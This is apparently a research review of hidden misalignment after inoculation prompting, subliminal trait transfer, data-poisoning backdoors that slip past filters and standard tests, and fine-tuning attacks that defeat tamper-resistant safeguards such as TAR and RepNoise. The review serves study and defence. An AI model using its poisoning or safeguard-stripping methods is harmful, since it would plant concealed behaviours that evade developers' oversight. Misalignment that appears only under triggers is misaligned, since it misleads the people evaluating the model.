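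Diluting the harmful data hides misalignment in a similar way. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system message asked for them in the form of Python code. An attacker who controls a fraction of a training set could therefore produce a misaligned model that passes the usual checks. Further training on harmless conversations reduced misalignment more than dilution did. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt.

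Inoculation leaves weaker triggers when the model learns from its own outputs. With the exact message used in training, GPT-4.1's misalignment was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Dubiński and colleagues offer this as one reason Anthropic's researchers had better results in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own attempts. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

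Two papers from September 2026 examine the leftover triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a variant that uses an invented word in the training message. Every tested prompt that contained a cue related to the message raised misalignment, and negating the message often failed to prevent this. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace part of the problem to using the same message on every example, which never shows the model good behaviour under other prompts. Their remedy, stratified inoculation, pairs a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary messages and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training. All other examples keep the inoculation message.

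The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to 48 broad questions under an ordinary assistant prompt. Each column shows a model trained on a different kind of harmful advice. In the second to fourth rows, 5% of the distinct examples were clean.

| Training | Finance | Extreme sports | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 33.9 | 59.9 |
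| Inoculation of every example | 28.5 | 11.0 | 29.3 |
| Stratified inoculation | 12.6 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Clean examples only | 17.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Stratified inoculation did about as well as training on clean data alone. The finance figures are the least reliable, because they count only coherent answers, and only about a fifth to a half of the fine-tuned models' answers were coherent. Narrow harm was also harder to suppress than broad harm. On prompts that did not ask for reckless financial advice, the finance model's average harm score was 79.1 out of 100 with ordinary inoculation, 28.6 with stratified inoculation, and 3.9 with clean data.

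Harmless prompts do not always bring the misalignment back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B, using a dataset of obvious lies, and found only three misaligned answers among 721 when the prompt contained a harmless cue. The original study had also reported a low rate for such cues. But Qwen3-32B can keep triggers after inoculation. In a related experiment with a longer training message, Dubiński and colleagues found triggered misalignment in the model, and training the model on its own answers did not substantially reduce it.

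*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help developers find prompts that bring back suppressed behaviour. Prompts that brought back more of it produced internal activity more like the activity the inoculation message produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength as a trigger better than similarity in wording did. A developer who wrote the message can use it to search for risky prompts, but someone who downloads the finished model usually doesn't know what the message was, or that there was one.

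## Traits passed between related models through unrelated data

A model can acquire a preference from training data that contains no visible trace of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They started with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. They told the teacher in a system message that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest, without the system message. Afterwards, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way, so the effect matters to any developer who trains one model on another's output.

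Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher with a strong preference for cats. The result depended heavily on how they fine-tuned the student. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, a student trained on 25,800 lists named the cat 3% of the time. With rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted form, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, the student named it 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA, but full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly when the student trained on 500,000 lists.

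Penalising large weight changes helped the teacher's preference pass to the student here, although Soligo and colleagues used a related penalty to keep harmful behaviour narrow. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat without a penalty, but named it 78% of the time with one. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student can't memorise individual lists, so training favours a simple change that fits all of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that almost none of the preference reached the student after a single direction was removed from the teacher's internal activity while the teacher wrote the lists.

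The student doesn't always learn the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as colours. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer grew by a larger factor than that of the answer the teacher favoured. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A test for one specific preference could therefore underestimate how much the student has changed.

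### Why a common starting point helps

A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, shows why it matters that teacher and student start from the same weights. Write θ₀ for those weights, and suppose the teacher's have since moved to θ₀ + εv, where v is the direction of the change and ε is a small number. Let X be a table of inputs, one per row. The teacher's outputs are X(θ₀ + εv) and the untrained student's are Xθ₀, so they differ by εXv. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by:

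η ε XᵀXv

The inner product of this step with v is positive if the student moves in broadly the same direction as the teacher did, and negative if it moves the opposite way:

v · (η ε XᵀXv) = η ε |Xv|²

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher can't move the student against v on any inputs, even ones unrelated to the trait. The product is zero only when Xv is zero, meaning the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on those inputs.

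Suppose the model has two weights, v is (3, −1) and the only input is (1, 1). Then Xv is 2, and the student moves in the direction (2, 2). Without the factor ηε, the inner product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is 2 squared. The student's first weight moves towards the teacher's value while the second moves away, so the guarantee applies to the overall direction, not to each weight or answer.

The guarantee fails if the student starts somewhere else. If it starts at θ₀ + d, the inner product becomes:

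η (ε |Xv|² − (Xv) · (Xd))

The second term can be positive or negative, and it will often be larger because ε is small. In the example, if ε is 0.1 and d is (1, 0), the bracket equals 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and the student moves against v. A linear student could still match the teacher after many steps on varied inputs, because only one set of weights would fit them all. In a neural network, many sets of weights can produce the same outputs on the training data, so a student can copy the number lists without acquiring the preference.

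Cloud and colleagues' theorem extends the argument to neural networks, which behave almost linearly over a small enough step. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same weights, and that the student takes a single small gradient step. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step on some objective, then to a first approximation the student's step can't make the student worse at that objective. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theorem does not guarantee that the two directions stay aligned over many steps.

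Kitkana and Arora tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, yet it averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the student's updates pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition, though the alignment was very weak, with an average similarity of 0.008 out of a possible 1. When they removed the aligned part of each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, so the weak alignment caused the digit learning.

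Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran similar experiments on digits and found that the student learned the teacher's task only if both started from the same weights. But the student's starting weights were random, while two separately pretrained language models have both learned from human text and may share some associations.

### Do language models need the same starting weights?

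Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether a teacher and student model must share an initialization for traits to pass between them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that this is necessary. They added random noise to a chat model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If it had passed through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened it. They conclude that the preference passes through accidental quirks in the weights, which the student must share to pick it up.

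The experiment shows that shared quirks can carry a preference, but not that they are required. Every student began as a copy of its teacher's original model, so Hadley and Gultepe inferred the requirement without testing a student with different starting weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran that test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models, mainly from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which researchers can vary the random initial weights, the pretraining text and its order separately. Some of the released Pythia models did not have the different initial weights they were supposed to have, so the team retrained two of them. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared each student with controls trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the animal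 a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
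| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition far more often than chance would explain, so the models do not strictly need to share a starting point, data order, text, size or architecture. But the preference was much weaker when the models differed. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability, although this was not a problem in OLMo.

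Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "initialization". Tang and colleagues use it to mean the random weights before pretraining. In the theorem, it means the weights the teacher and student had before fine-tuning, which for a language model are the pretrained ones. The teacher and student share those weights only in the two same-model rows, which show by far the strongest transfer. The theorem gives a condition under which a student will move towards its teacher, but it doesn't rule out transfer under other conditions, so the weaker results in the remaining rows don't contradict it.

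Tang and colleagues found evidence of one such route. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number had appeared first in a list. These artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If two separately trained models share even a weak association between certain numbers and an animal, these frequencies could transfer some of the preference between them. The experiment did not test whether this explains the transfer between different models.

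The team also had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The preferences are less hidden here, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the team removed the names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

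Results from larger chat models also suggest that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. A skill was harder to pass on. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters from a teacher's answers to other questions, and in one setup its accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

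### An attack that crosses model families

Ordinary text can pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one more easily than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a system message favouring some person, country or religion gives very short answers to general instructions. The researchers then remove any answer that matches one of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, and any in which another language model, told the target and how the attack works, detects any favour towards it. The remaining answers look like those of a model that has only learned to be brief.

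A Gemma-3 teacher passed its preferences to students from other model families. The table shows the percentage of the time each student named the target when asked for its favourite figure or religion. Control students, trained on answers from a teacher with no such message, never named it.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 96 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 40 |
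| Gemma-4-12B | 6 | 38 |

The attack also worked on GPT-4.1, even after another model reworded every answer. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 60% of the time after training on the reworded data, compared with 80% when Draganov and colleagues instead removed a random tenth of the data.

These results don't settle the dispute about number lists, because the answers probably still contain faint traces of meaning. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data included a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words, compared with 2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with that judge, rank-1 LoRA students named Catholicism about half as often. Draganov and colleagues themselves suggest that models learn similar links between wording and people or places during pretraining.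 A student would not need the teacher's weights to pick up such a signal.

### Clean data that activates a backdoor

Developers often mix training data from several sources. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean examples in such a mix can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones instead of weakening it. The team told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

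The team then added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users. The new student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student answered in German at most 4.0% of the time. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the rate was 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, but zero when all of them were.

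The clean lists make this possible by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the request to continue a list always appears with the name Michael, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the German-speaking teacher. Training on this data alone tends to link the trait to the request, the more prominent feature, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which contain no such request. The clean lists contain the same request without the trait, so only the name distinguishes the two kinds of data.

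Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a regression that has one weight for the task and one for the name. A penalty keeps both weights small. Its effect is the same as adding *a* imaginary examples in which the task appears without the trait and *c* in which the name does, with *a* much smaller than *c*. When a chat prompt contains the name, the student shows this fraction of the teacher's trait:

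L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, and with q at 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Fraction of trait shown |
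|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

The experiments mostly follow this pattern. When the team replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the student gave no answers in German. Removing the names from all the data also reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings. However, the formula is wrong about large amounts of poison. Gemma-3-4B learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000.

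The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. The team repeated it with a digit classifier, using a white patch as the trigger and mislabelled images as the poison. They also trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, with an inoculation prompt that asked for the cheating. After training on the cheating examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when tested with that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when four fifths of the training data were clean examples under an ordinary prompt. When tested with the ordinary prompt, the model trained on this mixture had a rate of 4.5%, close to the untrained model's, so a standard test would have missed the increase.

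### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Larger datasets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. In that case, a larger dataset may also give the attacker more places to insert those examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after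 the trigger, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples in a dataset matters in phantom transfer. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% share.

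The likely reason for the difference is that Souly and colleagues' attack used a trigger and this one did not. Suppose a single weight w represents a general liking for Catholicism, and each poisoned example pulls it towards 1 while each clean example pulls it towards 0. The value with the smallest total squared error is the poisoned share:

w = poisoned / (poisoned + clean)

This is 0.4 for both of Draganov and colleagues' datasets. If the weight instead multiplies a trigger, the clean examples can't change it because they don't contain the trigger, just as clean images couldn't change the weight attached to the attacker's mark in the arctic fox example. The result then depends on the number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

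Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier result that fits this explanation. In subliminal learning without a trigger, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer. But comparing the two main studies does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because one planted an obvious behaviour, mostly during pretraining, and the other planted a faint preference during fine-tuning.

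The dilution experiments show that neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough by itself to predict whether the attack works. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor, so there is a minimum number. Yet 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect until the team added clean ones, and the same poisoned share could work in a large dataset and fail in a small one. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues always matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and received a refusal. The training data therefore already contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, so they could not have observed clean data strengthening the attack.

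A developer who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone may therefore conclude that the batch is harmless when it isn't. The trial has to include the other data that the developer plans to mix with the batch, and the tests have to include the trigger, which the developer may not know. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before combining sources, developers remove or standardise anything that identifies an example's source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote it. They have not tested this, and it would not remove a trigger in the user's request, such as a name.

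## Training models against simulated tampering

Developers can test their own training data before using it, but they can't test the data others will use to fine-tune a model after downloading its weights, so they have to build in protection before releasing them. One way is to simulate the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, checking whether its safeguards survive, and adjusting the original until they do. FAB uses the same two-level training for the opposite purpose.

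*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-known method of this kind. In the paper's tests, TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Other researchers then broke it by changing small details of the attack, and later experiments suggest that most defences of this type only delay the loss of safeguards.

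### How TAR works

TAR begins with a model that already has some safeguard, which need not resist tampering. It then repeats this cycle:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it safer, and apply that change to θ.
4. In the same update, adjust θ to preserve the model's ability on ordinary text.

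The full objective is:

minimise over θ: λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of S(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and S is low when the attacked copy is still safe. R, which preserves ability, is the model's usual prediction loss on ordinary text plus a penalty for any change in its internal activity on that text. The two λs set the balance.

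Step 3 uses the same shortcut as FAB, so the developer doesn't have to differentiate through 64 training steps. Suppose one weight starts at 2 and the simulated attack moves it to −1. TAR calculates whether the attacked model would be safer with that weight above or below −1, then moves the original weight of 2 in that direction. To save more computation, TAR also measures safety at several points along each attack, so one run serves as several attacks of different lengths.

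The choice of S matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose S to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to raise the loss sharply over the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then recovered. They had more success with entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. In one test of the finished model, the attacker's loss stayed at or above 7 for all 1,000 steps. At a loss of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.1%.

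### What TAR protected and what it cost

The main experiments concerned knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unable to answer questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They then attacked the model with 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25. The unlearning method in the table is LLMU, the best of the alternatives they tested.

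| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Unlearning method, after attack | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR kept accuracy on restricted knowledge close to chance on average, but the model lost about 11 points of accuracy on other subjects. Giving the safety term a quarter of its usual weight reduced that loss in the biosecurity model, which then scored 62.5% on other subjects. However, its accuracy on restricted knowledge after attack rose to 39.9%.

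Most of the protection came from the rehearsals. With the initial safeguard alone, biosecurity accuracy was 61.6% after attack. Longer rehearsals gave longer protection, but the results also depended on which attacks the developers rehearsed. Attackers could restore an early version's accuracy to 58.7% by training it first on ordinary data and then on harmful data. Tamirisa and colleagues could fix this weakness only because they found it before release. After they added this sequence to the rehearsals, accuracy after such attacks fell to 29.7%.

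TAR protected refusals much less well, though they are closer to what an attacker on learned values would target. For refusals, S rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get round refusals worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

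### Four kinds of defence

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and sorts their training objectives into four templates, each of which adds something to ordinary safety training.

| Template | What the developer adds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Training to stay safe under any limited change to the weights or internal activity | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
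| Information removal | Training that turns the model's internal activity on harmful text into noise | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A penalty on the model's behaviour after a simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | A link that makes harmful learning damage other abilities | SEAM, SDD |

TAR is a look-ahead defence. In general form, these methods minimise:

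L(θ) + λ × P(θ′), where θ′ = the weights after a simulated attack on θ

L is the ordinary safety-training loss, and P is a penalty that differs between methods. TAR looks 64 steps ahead, while Booster looks one step ahead and penalises any fall in the attacker's loss. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, AntiDote trains against LoRA changes that a second network generates to attack the model, so the survey's text also discusses it as a look-ahead method.

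The survey also groups the defences by which of the attacker's two goals they try to block, a harmful model or a capable one. Most try to block the harmful learning, so that the model keeps refusing or never regains the restricted knowledge. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD instead allow the harmful learning but try to make it destroy the model's general ability. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests fluently but irrelevantly, so that an attacker who undoes this habit should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

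SEAM minimises the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The similarity is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions. For example, in a model with two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and an ordinary gradient of (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.8. An attacker who takes a gradient step of size η on the harmful loss lowers that loss by about η and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.8η.

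This trap may stop working once the attacker has moved the model away from its released weights, because the gradients there may no longer oppose each other. Also, unless the gradients are exactly opposite, some steps lower both losses. In the example, changing the weights by −η × (0.2, 0.6) lowers each loss by 0.2η. A self-destructing model therefore needs tests against attackers who try to preserve its abilities, as well as those who train only on harmful data.

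### Small changes that overturned the results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original attacks on TAR and RepNoise. They used the models the developers had released and only the kinds of attack the developers said those models could resist.

A model defended with RepNoise reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original tests always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the same attack made an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine but unrepresentative.

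The same thing happened with TAR. Qi and colleagues reran three attacks on the biosecurity model. Two had originally failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy only to about 45%. This time, each attack raised accuracy above 60% in its best of five runs, the one an attacker would keep.

Other small changes also helped the attacker:

- **Training software.** With a widely used open-source trainer instead of the developers' own code, attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently. RepNoise then gave no more protection than ordinary safety training.
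- **The start of training.** TAR causes enormous gradients in the attacker's first few steps, which seem to damage the model before it can learn anything. When the researchers raised the learning rate more gradually, this largely disappeared and the attack reliably restored most of the knowledge.
- **The data.** Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that it was never meant to forget restored much of its accuracy on biosecurity questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back many of the harmful answers.

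The last result is the most informative about how the defences work, because harmless text can't teach a model the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. The knowledge must still have been there, which is one argument for keeping hazardous text out of pretraining. Changing the form of the questions also suggested that knowledge remained in the first released version of TAR. It scored about 25% on biosecurity in the standard format but over 45% when the researchers used the model's chat format and let it answer freely. A second version fixed this, but it also reacted badly to harmless questions about biology.

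Qi and colleagues also object to judging a defence by its average result. If nine attacks leave accuracy at 25% and a tenth restores it to 70%, the average is only 29.5%, but an attacker needs only the tenth. In the original TAR study, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations on one method with the same dataset. The study reported that one of them, which used LoRA, largely broke the safeguard.

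In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software fault. It had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used in TAR's training. With the fault corrected, the protection held for 500 steps under nearly all attacks, but by 1,000 steps the results varied from run to run. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had reported that its defence was sensitive to the random seed. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed in a single pass with another.

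Both defences may still have some value. Qi and colleagues compare evaluating such defences to rating safes, where one standard certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Developers of a defence for open weights could make a similarly limited claim if they state which attacks they tested and for how long.

### Continuing the attack

Long attacks are a particular problem because the developer has to finish the defence before release, and the attacker can then train for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker simply keeps training. They applied six of the fifteen defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, which gave 72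 runs. They did not test TAR or any defence based on information removal.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end of the run than at release. Their scores on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench also uses, rose by 0.372 on average, but the increases varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defenses often delayed the rise only briefly.

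Some runs ended differently. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is the share of 600 multiple-choice questions, most with four options, that the model answered correctly.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
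| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model lose its abilities, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only 7 points of ability and became about as harmful as the undefended Llama. Qwen3 with VAA did lose most of its ability, and by the end of training it performed little better than guessing. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as training continued.

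VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. VAA perturbs the weights during safety training and emphasizes the safety examples that the model handles worst. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But this model's ability at release was already far below the undefended Zephyr's 0.664, so VAA may have made it worse at learning in general rather than specifically blocking harmful learning. Both explanations fit the results, and the same defence was much less effective on the other models.

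Each run used a single random seed, and the attacker trained only on harmful examples, without trying to preserve the model's ability. The results might therefore understate what a more careful attacker could achieve, especially against self-destruction. Zloczower and colleagues also note that the limit of three passes is arbitrary, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not last under a longer attack. They recommend reporting harmfulness and ability throughout an attack, compared with an undefended model given the same training. The testing framework *TamperTest* also measures both during fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

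*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) later tested TAR under long training too, comparing it with RepNoise and a new defence, BECON. BECON tries to put the released model on a plateau, where the slope of the harmful loss is so small that the attacker's first steps achieve little. If the gradient has length g, a step of length ρ lowers the loss by about ρ × g. With ρ at 0.1, shortening the gradient from 2 to 0.1 reduces the attacker's gain from 0.2 to 0.01. BECON also makes the loss bend much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

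They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

A test that stopped after five or ten passes would have made BECON look almost invulnerable. After 100, it was only two or three points better than the others. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect, and at the two highest settings all three defences ended between 52% and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The delay might still be worth having because it forces attackers to train for longer, but many attackers could run 100 passes over a small dataset.

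### PATCHER and the reusable attack vector

If simulating short attacks gives short-lived protection, an obvious remedy is to simulate longer ones. This takes a lot of compute in TAR, which runs a new 64-step attack before every update to the model. PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced in June, needs less compute because it uses each attack many times.

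PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps. It then subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones, which gives the attack vector δ, a record of how far and in which direction the attack moved every weight. For the next 1,000 updates, it trains the model to minimise:

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α is 0.5. The model therefore has to give safe answers both with its current weights and with the attack added to them. After 1,000 updates, PATCHER simulates a new attack on the improved model, and it repeats this cycle 15 times. It uses about one simulated attack step for every three updates, while TAR uses 64 per update.

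Suppose again that the model refuses harmful requests only while one weight is above zero, and that a simulated attack moves that weight from 2 to −1, so the attack vector is −3. Training the model to refuse both with and without the vector added pushes the weight above 3, say to 4, and the same attack would then leave it at 1. The vector remains useful as long as an attack would still change the updated model in roughly the same way. But an attack that went twice as far would move the weight from 4 to −2, and the model would stop refusing.

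The defense was weaker when the researchers reused the same vector for longer. When they replaced it every 200 updates, a later attack raised the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 8.8%. The rate was 11.0% when they replaced it every 500 updates and 18.2% when they replaced it every 1,000, the setting in their main experiments.

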